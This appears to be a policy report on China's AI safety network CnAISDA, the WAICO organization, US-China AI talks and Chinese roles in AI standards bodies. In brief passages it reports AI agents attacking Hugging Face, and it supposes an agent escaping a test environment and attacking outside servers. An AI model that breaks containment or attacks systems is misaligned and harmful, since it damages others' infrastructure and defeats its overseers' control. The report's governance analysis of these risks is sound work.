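China took part in the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes. A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of experts, well connected in the government and abroad, who wanted a Chinese institution that could join the discussion. It draws on dozens of interviews and singles out four people.

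Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and leads Tsinghua University's College of AI. He convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. In July 2024 he told an audience in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), advises the State Council. In 2021 the science ministry's advisory body, which he then chaired, called for AI to remain under human control.

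Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and became CnAISDA's public champion, although its website did not mention her. The fourth, Zeng Yi, was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI. He seems to have been the first to use the name in public, in a September 2024 slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

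By then several groups were competing for the role. At a conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists had welcomed the idea of a national institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. The party leadership's call in July for a system to supervise AI *anquan* also encouraged some experts. A Shanghai safety institute opened that month, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) opened in September. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese national institute also appeared. One used the same Chinese name as CnAISDA but listed no people or organizations.

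The competition was still unresolved when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that countries from Kenya to Singapore were taking part. Individual Chinese experts attended some sessions, but China was not among the ten founding members. DigiChina lists the explanations that observers discussed in private: bureaucratic friction in Beijing, organizers who preferred like-minded countries, and Chinese officials who feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. None has been confirmed, and all three could be true.

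### The launch and the founding document

CnAISDA held its first event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. More than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue chaired the meeting and introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. In his speech, Tegmark proposed that powerful systems should have to meet safety standards before deployment, as new drugs do, while an official from an MIIT laboratory described uses of AI in farming and medicine.

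The founding document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese, makes six proposals. Two are more ambitious than anything in AIIA's company pledges. The first proposal is that the international community should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This would require someone to monitor leading developers, including Chinese ones, and CnAISDA has no known means of doing so.

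The third proposal concerns catastrophic and existential risks. The English version asks for "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, while the Chinese version asks for early warnings about them without mentioning thresholds. The English version is more demanding because countries would have to agree on a threshold in advance and measure models against it, whereas anyone can issue a warning.

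Fu also used the launch to defend Chinese industry. In a newspaper article at the time, she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also makes problems easier to find.

### What the Chinese name means

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association", leaves out "research" and puts safety before development. Singer and colleagues suggest that the order may be deliberate, to stress safety abroad and development at home. They add that "association" may help avoid confusion with the international network of institutes.

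The organizers were not consistent about the name, though. Fu called it a "Network" in English, and I-AIIG's report on the launch put "development" before "safety" in its headline but reversed the order further down. Translation may partly explain the difference. "Network" more accurately describes what the eight institutions set up.

### Eight founders and no office

CnAISDA's founders are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two MIIT bodies, CAICT and CCID. None belongs to the CAC, and neither CNCERT nor TC260 is a founder. However, CnAISDA's website lists two of the five leaders of TC260's WG9, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, as experts, so they can carry ideas between the two bodies.

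CCID is the most surprising founder because it has done little work on AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the national semiconductor association, and Singer and colleagues think it might provide similar support to CnAISDA. Or it might be there to speak for industrial development. CCID also does work for the military industry, which could make some foreign governments wary.

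Tsinghua is the hub of CnAISDA. The network's address and telephone number are at the university, where Yao, Xue and Fu all work. In early 2025 its website was only in English and named ten experts but no director. A writer for Geopolitechs who attended events in Paris called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and in October 2025 AI Frontiers still found no dedicated staff or separate budget. CnAISDA was founded in February 2025, though *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the US institute MIRI, gives the date as June 2025.

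CnAISDA's relationship with the government is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and Concordia AI reports that Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission was the first official to confirm this publicly, in a July 2025 speech. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the commission might be CnAISDA's sponsor. Huo's speech is consistent with that suggestion but does not prove it, since officials often speak at events their own agencies do not supervise. No ministry has publicly taken responsibility for CnAISDA's work.

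Little of this had changed by late 2026. In July, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and listed the same eight founders. Its stated aims, which at the launch emphasized dialogue with foreign institutes, now also include research on evaluating frontier models and work on safety standards. There is no sign that CnAISDA has hired staff for this work.

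### Standalone and networked institutes

Canada, France and India also divided the work of a safety institute among several existing organizations, as China did with CnAISDA. Britain and the United States created new government organizations, which have since been renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | Britain | United States | Canada, France and India | CnAISDA |
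|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Government organization | Government organization under the Department of Commerce | Several existing organizations share the task | Coalition of eight institutions, with no known legal form of its own |
| Staff and budget | Over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year (as of 2025) | Its own, from the government | Largely those of the participating organizations | None known |
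| Access to models | Through developers, sometimes before release | Through developers, sometimes before release | Depends on the organization | None of its own |
| Own testing | Yes, including biology and cyberattacks | Yes, including biology and cyberattacks | Depends on the organization | None; some members test models |
| Power to speak for the state | Part of the government | Part of the government | Canada and France sit in the international network; India does not | Claims to represent China in talks with other institutes, with no known power to commit a ministry |

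CnAISDA is structured like the French and Indian institutes, but its subject matter resembles that of the early British one. Singer and colleagues point out that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founding document, published a month later, did cover existential risk.

The contrast between one institute and many can also be exaggerated. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. The British institute is still much easier to deal with, because the same body can test a model, publish the result and represent the government. In China, a foreign partner might need the Shanghai AI Laboratory to test a model and a ministry to represent the government.

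### The plenary of July 2025

CnAISDA's next major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary session at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. The speakers included Yao, Xue, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and a vice mayor of Shanghai. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT gave his warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at this session. *Live* (2025), an advance notice from the state broadcaster CGTN for a CnAISDA forum at the conference, gave the theme as "AI Development and Security".

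Singer and colleagues wrote in June that the conference would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence, judged by how much attention top leaders gave to safety and whether it produced concrete commitments. The result was modest by that measure. Premier Li Qiang's message was close to his message the year before, and the plenary's most specific outcome was a revised version of the AIIA pledges. The number of forums on AI safety and governance rose only from 15 to 16.

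The plenary still made the subject more prominent, and some of its content was new to a Chinese audience. AI Frontiers mentions discussions of technical verification (ways to check whether a developer or country is keeping an agreement) and of risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Zhang Li, the head of CCID, also spoke, which suggests that the industrial side of the network was at least willing to appear at a safety event.

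### The closed dialogue of July 2026

A year later CnAISDA turned to a narrower and more technical subject. On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi opened WAIC, it held a closed evening meeting on evaluation, standards and cooperation for frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank, co-hosted it. I-AIIG reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. I-AIIG does not say whether any attendees worked for a foreign safety institute.

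Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained its Safety Capability Maturity Model. The participants then discussed whether countries could recognize one another's standards and what role safety institutes should have.

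Mutual recognition means that one country accepts a test done in another instead of repeating it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and Singapore agrees to rely on the result. Both sides would need the same tasks, number of attempts and marking rules. They would have to confirm that the model on sale in Singapore is the version the laboratory tested. Singapore would also need some assurance that the laboratory had no reason to be lenient.

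Yao proposed building trust through open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. The founders vary widely in how far they meet these conditions. A foreign institute could repeat some of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, but nobody could accept CAICT's anonymous scores without knowing which model each one refers to. The maturity model might be an easier place to start because auditors can compare companies' procedures without handling dangerous material.

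The meeting produced no published agreement. An action plan released at WAIC in 2025 had already proposed shared platforms for mutually recognized safety tests, and Zhou raised the idea again at WG9's first meeting in March 2026. The idea has gained support among Chinese experts, but no foreign institute has publicly agreed to a trial.

### Outside the international network

The international network would be the obvious place to negotiate such a trial. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese participants in Paris saw the network, which the United States led at the time, as an attempt to standardize model testing within the West and so create a de facto regulatory system without China. They feared that China would respond with a rival system, as had happened with internet and data governance. DigiChina thought CnAISDA might make it possible for China to join the network but expected continued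 opposition.

The network has since changed its name and emphasis. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the San Diego workshops focused on building agreement about evaluation. The UK AISI (2026) lists the same ten members for the 2026 meeting in Seoul as at the start: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

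It is unclear whether CnAISDA has asked to join. India's absence suggests that having an institute isn't enough for membership. The new focus on measurement should make Chinese participation easier, since scientists can compare test methods without agreeing on politics. Chinese labs can use some of the methods without membership, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory does with Britain's Inspect software. But Chinese testers who adopt a foreign tool after its release have less say in its design than members who help write the methods.

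US policy makes closer contact harder. In March 2025, the US government put BAAI, which is part of the network, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organizations named. The listing does not forbid scientific discussion, but according to AI Frontiers it is likely to discourage exchanges because its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. A US official would have to consider this before starting a project with the network.

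Foreign institutions have also worked with Chinese ones without going through CnAISDA. Singapore cooperated with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute approached Chinese organizations directly. According to Beijing Normal University, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chaired the opening of the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance in 2025.

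The same two men led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. People from CAICT, Tsinghua, Peking University, the British Standards Institution and the European group SaferAI contributed, but CnAISDA is not among the organizations listed. The report recommends that countries coordinate safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence, a subject also discussed at CnAISDA's dialogue in July. Foreign experts now have at least two Chinese platforms for much the same conversation, and the World Internet Conference is the one close to the CAC, the main AI regulator.

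### How well the network has worked

Supporters of the design can argue that it spared the government from choosing one of several competing institutions. A single institute under MIIT might have met resistance from the CAC, and one in Beijing might have disappointed Shanghai. CnAISDA includes strong institutions from both cities, which probably made it easier to launch. But the organizers still had to choose members, and they left out the CAC's institutes and the new safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Zeng, who directs Beijing-AISI, is also one of CnAISDA's experts. The competing platforms suggest that the rivalry continued after the launch.

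A network can also use existing expertise, which was an advantage in China because CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were testing models before CnAISDA existed. The network also gave the laboratory more international exposure. In 2024, IAPS found few examples of the laboratory's engagement abroad, but by 2026 the laboratory's researchers were presenting their work to foreign delegations at a CnAISDA event.

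In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Paul Triolo sees a sensible division of labour, in which Shanghai builds the technical tools for evaluation while institutes in Beijing define the risks and the international standards. The July dialogue does not fit this division neatly. Tsinghua, in Beijing, presented technical benchmarks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the maturity model, a kind of work that Triolo associates with Tsinghua. CAICT, also in Beijing, runs a large testing programme. CnAISDA could have assigned tasks or combined its members' results, but it has not published a joint evaluation.

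The third advantage, speed, is doubtful. A network needs no new building or law, yet CnAISDA appeared fifteen months after Bletchley and five months after Zeng's slide. Britain set up a standalone institute faster because it could convert an existing government taskforce. The delay in China probably came from deciding who would take part and who would lead, and there is still no public answer on who leads.

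CnAISDA's main weakness is therefore that nobody is accountable for results. The founding document called for early warnings about catastrophic systems. Almost two years later, CnAISDA has no director who could be asked whether anyone has set up a warning system, and no annual report that might mention one. Its domestic influence is also hard to find. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to Chinese companies and people close to the regulators at WAIC in 2026, reports that authorities still focused mainly on controlling information and that loss of control was largely absent from developers' priorities. He did see some safety institutions paying more attention to loss of control. CnAISDA may have contributed to that, but so may its members acting alone.

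CnAISDA also has no right to examine models before release, because none of its eight member institutions has one. Triolo found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that the laboratory's findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The CAC's filing procedure would be the most practical route to earlier access, but CnAISDA has no known part in it.

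A more complicated objection is that CnAISDA doesn't provide a single partner for joint tests. The British and US institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A similar test with China would need an organization that can obtain the model, agree on the tasks, protect sensitive results and sign a joint report. CnAISDA can do none of this alone. Singer and colleagues argue that a clear point of contact could still be useful even if it adds no new capacity, and this is true for outsiders who don't know whom to approach in Beijing.

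Canada and France have networked institutes and belong to the international group, so the network structure itself is not the obstacle. CnAISDA lacks an office with the authority to assign a test to one member and obtain the government's consent for it. The founders could set up such an office at Tsinghua without giving up the network, but a ministry would have to support it openly, and the other ministries would have to accept that choice.

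## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the talks between governments

Ministries and senior politicians conduct China's AI negotiations with other governments, and CnAISDA has no known part in them. In July 2026 the foreign minister signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The foreign ministry led the first AI talks with Britain, in 2025, and a vice premier led the AI talks with the United States in September 2026. Public accounts of these talks name no Chinese technical institute among the participants. However, the subjects planned for the next round with the United States include risk grading, incident reports and model testing, which the institutes already work on.

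### What WAICO is for

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Xi and a vice foreign minister promoted it abroad that autumn, but AI Safety in China found the details still sparse. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization meant to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

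The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no member of the G7 or the European Union, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, though that date may apply only to Russia. China has invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relays a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur.

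WAICO's stated tasks are mostly about development, and none involves testing models or setting binding rules. It is supposed to help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. When Xi presented it at WAIC, he offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for affordable access to computing power and models and proposed a department for AI ethics.

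They don't assign any work to Chinese institutes either. The institutes are most likely to become involved through training. In May 2025 the foreign ministry hosted a workshop at Tsinghua University for 37 representatives of 35 developing countries, and WAICO could easily copy that arrangement. The institutes could also supply safety tests. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026), a Fudan University report, lists safety evaluation tools among the things that cooperation with developing countries should provide. A government that adopted CAICT's benchmark would get a working test without having to write one, but it would also adopt CAICT's view of which political answers are acceptable. Through training and tests, WAICO could spread Chinese practice without any formal authority.

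Specialists disagree about how far this will go. Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States and bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had little success, and wants a broader range of countries to sign before she believes WAICO is gaining traction. Nine more have since signed, but Iran, which joined in August, does little to broaden the range. Alvin Wang Graylin, in the collection he produced with colleagues, agrees that the intent is competitive but finds that the programme closely matches a fund the UN secretary-general has proposed for AI skills, data and computing power. He therefore recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluation.

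### Has WAICO displaced CnAISDA?

One prediction in 2025 was that WAICO would displace CnAISDA as China's main institution for international engagement on AI. WAICO outranks CnAISDA. It has a treaty and member governments, and Xi called its founding "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

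But the two serve different groups. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA held its closed dialogue on frontier AI with delegates from countries including Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, none of which had joined WAICO. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the same collection, saw CnAISDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and TC260 represented in workshops and international discussions throughout that week. A foreign scientist who wants to compare tests for dangerous capabilities still has no reason to go to WAICO. That could change if the European Union accepted China's invitation, because WAICO would then include governments strongly interested in regulating advanced models.

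The ministries are a greater threat to CnAISDA's position. CnAISDA presents itself as China's representative in talks with foreign institutes, but since 2025 the governments that run those institutes have been able to talk to Chinese officials directly.

### Who has led the official talks

| Talks | Chinese side | Other side | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign policy experts | Technical experts | None of substance |
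| Britain, Beijing, 20 May 2025 | Foreign ministry's arms control department, with the economic planning commission, MOST, MIIT and the CAC | Foreign Office, with the technology department, Cabinet Office and trade department | A short Chinese summary |
| United States, September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | An incident channel and a further round |

The Geneva meeting failed partly because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted export controls lifted. That November, the two presidents did agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that the US administration changed in early 2025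 and a second round of talks never took place.

Sun Xiaobao, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation in the talks with Britain. MIIT and the CAC sent officials, so the ministries above CAICT and CNCERT were represented, although the institutes themselves were not. China's summary mentioned healthy development, help for developing countries and further exchanges. The newsletter AI Safety in China could not establish whether the two sides had discussed frontier risks, and Britain had not published its own account when the issue came out. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the technology department, so its staff may have attended without being listed.

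Talks with the United States resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said they could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The talks took about four months to begin. The first round was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) lists He Lifeng and Bessent as the chairs. During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and on another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

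The trade channel gives AI talks a regular schedule and two leaders with direct access to their presidents. It also places AI safety alongside the dispute over chips. Graylin reports that his Chinese contacts at WAIC most often asked for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns that earlier talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Trade officials are also some distance from the technical staff and have to borrow experts from other parts of the government.

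### The incident channel and the second round

They will need those experts if the planned agenda survives. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media lists three subjects for the next round, based partly on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, including which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control
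- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information
- how to involve more countries

Bessent added a fourth in November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

TC260's five-level scheme could be a starting point for grading, but it might give a modest grade to an unreleased model that broke out of a laboratory's test environment, even though the other government would certainly want to know about it. The two governments also use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Chinese announcements still use "artificial intelligence".

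EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese developer and attacked servers in California, CNCERT could trace the attack and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could help explain the agent's behaviour, but neither has a known right to demand the developer's records. Someone would also have to decide within hours whether the case was serious enough to tell Washington.

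Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second round of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, with preparations again under the trade framework. On 24 November, the columnist Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin (2026) that the dialogue should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

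The agenda already goes further than some visitors to WAIC expected. In the summer, Graylin thought Chinese regulators were unlikely to support proposals about loss of control, and that misuse in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry was a more promising subject. Yuyuan Tantian's list, however, includes models that escape or slip out of control. Graylin's doubts may still prove right, because an agenda item is easier to accept than a duty to report.

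### The unofficial dialogues

Institute staff have a clearer role in unofficial or "track two" dialogues, where academics and retired officials meet foreign counterparts without committing their governments. Andrew Yao has met Western scientists in such dialogues. Xue Lan helped draft the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of AI safety research priorities to which more than 100 experts contributed. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026.

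Some of these discussions are technical. At one WAIC session in 2026, participants drew on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which the two navies accepted common signals and procedures without trusting each other or adopting the same laws. An AI version would include a shared list of incident types, a standard report form and agreed thresholds for raising an alarm. Graylin also heard several people in Shanghai support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

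The incident channel is the idea most likely to have passed from unofficial circles into an official text. On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy called a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and crisis communication. The governments announced almost the same thing in September.

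This sequence doesn't show that either scholar influenced the negotiators. Countries have long used hotlines for other dangers, so officials could have thought of one themselves. OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments a new reason to want a hotline. No official has credited the idea to an institute. The scholars may still have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept by showing that respected Chinese experts supported it.

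Cai also wrote that China would exchange evaluation methods on equal terms but would not join a risk assessment system that the United States had defined alone. Bessent had spoken in May of putting American best practices and values into AI models and then spreading them around the world. An evaluation designed jointly by institutes from both countries would avoid this objection, but the institutes would first need a model that both could test.

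### Access to the models

According to a press report in May 2026, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to its newest model. If the report is accurate, this was one company's decision about one request, and the company could later reverse it. A government order the following month restricted access much more broadly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to make sure it complied. While the order applied, neither a Chinese nor a British institute could have tested either model, even with Anthropic's consent.

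News agencies reported in July that Chinese officials were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. By late October China had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

Open models are therefore the most practical place to begin joint testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a foreign institute could each download the same version of a DeepSeek or Qwen model without asking the developer for access, run the same tasks and compare scores. They could find out whether their methods give the same results and, if not, why. They would learn much less about the closed American models behind some of the year's most alarming incidents.

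## Chinese institutes in ISO/IEC and ITU standardization

Chinese and foreign institutes have to agree on definitions and test methods before they can compare scores on an open model. A joint committee of the standards organizations ISO and IEC already writes international AI standards, as does the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. CESI organizes China's participation in the joint committee, while MIIT draws on CAICT and the telecoms companies for work at the ITU. By September 2024, Chinese experts had led six of the joint committee's 32 publications, but China has adopted few of the committee's standards at home.

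### One vote among forty

The joint committee, SC 42, is made up of national standards bodies. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO, Wael Diab, an American, has chaired it from the start and will do so until the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists more than 800 experts and 25 observer countries. It gives the number of participating members, which must vote, as 40 in one place and 45 in another.

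Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organizations' common rulebook, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, not counting abstentions. In a committee of this size, at least five participating members must also promise to send experts.

China cannot pass or block a text with its vote alone. Suppose that 40 members receive a Chinese proposal and 10 abstain. Of the 30 that vote, 20 must be in favour, so China needs the support of 19 other countries, and 11 opponents can stop the proposal. For a finished international standard, there is also a limit on negative votes, which can be no more than a quarter of all votes cast. If the same 30 countries vote 22 to 8, the standard fails despite 73% support.

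In Versailles in October 2024, SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, considered a Chinese proposal for a framework for describing machine-learning models. Britain and the United States objected and seven countries abstained, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), but the subcommittee still sent the proposal to a twelve-week ballot. By July 2025 it was an approved project.

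The ITU's standardization arm, ITU-T, relies on "contributions and consensus decisions" from 194 member states and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. Specialized study groups draft the standards. Under ITU-T's rules, most technical drafts go through a fast procedure with a four-week online review, and are approved at the end if they attract no substantial comments.

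Governments have the final say in the ITU on drafts with policy or regulatory implications. The ITU first asks them whether the study group should consider a draft for approval, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. A single delegation can still block approval at the study group's meeting. A country acting alone can therefore stop a sensitive text much more easily in the ITU than in SC 42, although it is no easier for it to get its own text approved.

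### Who represents China

SAC, the national standards body, holds China's seat in SC 42. A Chinese mirror committee, also called SC42, prepares the country's positions, and CESI runs its secretariat. In July 2025 the mirror committee had 62 expert members, 602 company members and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It had also registered 106 people as experts in the international committee, 23 of them recruited in 2024. The companies bring no extra votes, but they give CESI a large pool of engineers to send to drafting meetings.

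MIIT coordinates candidates from institutes and companies for ITU posts. The ITU's published list of nominations shows that the ministry proposed Wei Liang of CAICT for vice-chair of the security study group, and staff of China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei for similar posts. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly decides which nominees to appoint, and it chose the officers for 2025–2028 in New Delhi in October 2024, as ITU's *电信标准化局第1号通函* (2024) announced.

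The table's information on Chinese posts in SC 42 comes from the committee's resolutions, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), a history of the committee that lists its officers, and SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The information on Chinese posts in the ITU comes from the ITU's management lists, including *SG21*, *SG5*, *SG11*, *SG13* and *SG20RG-AP*.

| Group | Post | Holder | Date or term |
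|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, working group on data | Convenor (head of the group) | A Chinese expert | December 2025 |
| SC 42, working group on computational approaches | Convenor and secretary | Chinese experts; Sun Ning was convenor in November 2024 | December 2025 |
| SC 42, controllability of automated AI systems | Project editor | Cao Xiaoqi | Reappointed October 2024 |
| SC 42, knowledge engineering | Project editor | Li Ruiqi | Reappointed October 2024 |
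| ITU SG21, multimedia and cable television | Chair | Noah Luo, Huawei | 2025–2028 |
| ITU SG5, environment | Vice-chair | Qi Shuguang, CAICT | 2025–2028 |
| ITU SG11, protocols and testing | Vice-chair | Li Cheng, CAICT | 2025–2028 |
| ITU SG13, future networks | Vice-chair | Zhang Yuan, China Telecom | 2025–2028 |
| ITU SG20, internet of things and smart cities | Vice-chair of a working party | Jia Xiongwei, China Unicom | 2025–2028 |
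| ITU SG20, Asia-Pacific group | Vice-chair | Ma Chao, MIIT | 2025–2028 |

An American led the data working group in November 2024, so China's leadership of it is recent. This is the most useful post on the list for AI governance because the group works on training data quality. CAICT's two vice-chairs serve in groups where AI is a side issue.

China also holds posts in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, which met in Chengdu in November 2025. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that a Chinese expert chairs JTC 1's subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces and another leads a group that coordinates work on drones.

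### From a proposal to a standard

SC 42's standard on knowledge engineering (building structured stores of knowledge for software to use) was developed under Chinese leadership throughout. The committee agreed in April 2020 to hold a ballot on the idea and approved the project in October. Li Ruiqi edited the text in the working group on computational approaches, which has had a Chinese convenor since it was set up. ISO and IEC published the standard in 2024, four years after the first decision. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18 to 36 months as usual for traditional standards procedures, so this one was slower than most.

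A more ambitious Chinese project, on the risks of generative AI, is still in progress. SAC proposed it in April 2024 in *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) and nominated An Qing of Alibaba to lead it. SAC asked for a technical specification, which contains less settled requirements than a full standard and needs only a two-thirds majority for publication.

The case for the project was that existing standards left gaps. ISO/IEC 23894 describes how to manage general AI risk but doesn't list the sources of risk in generative systems. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organization manages AI, lacks controls specific to those systems. Neither makes clear who should deal with a given risk, whether the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it or someone else. The specification would assign these responsibilities for each stage of a system's life, from design to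 retirement.

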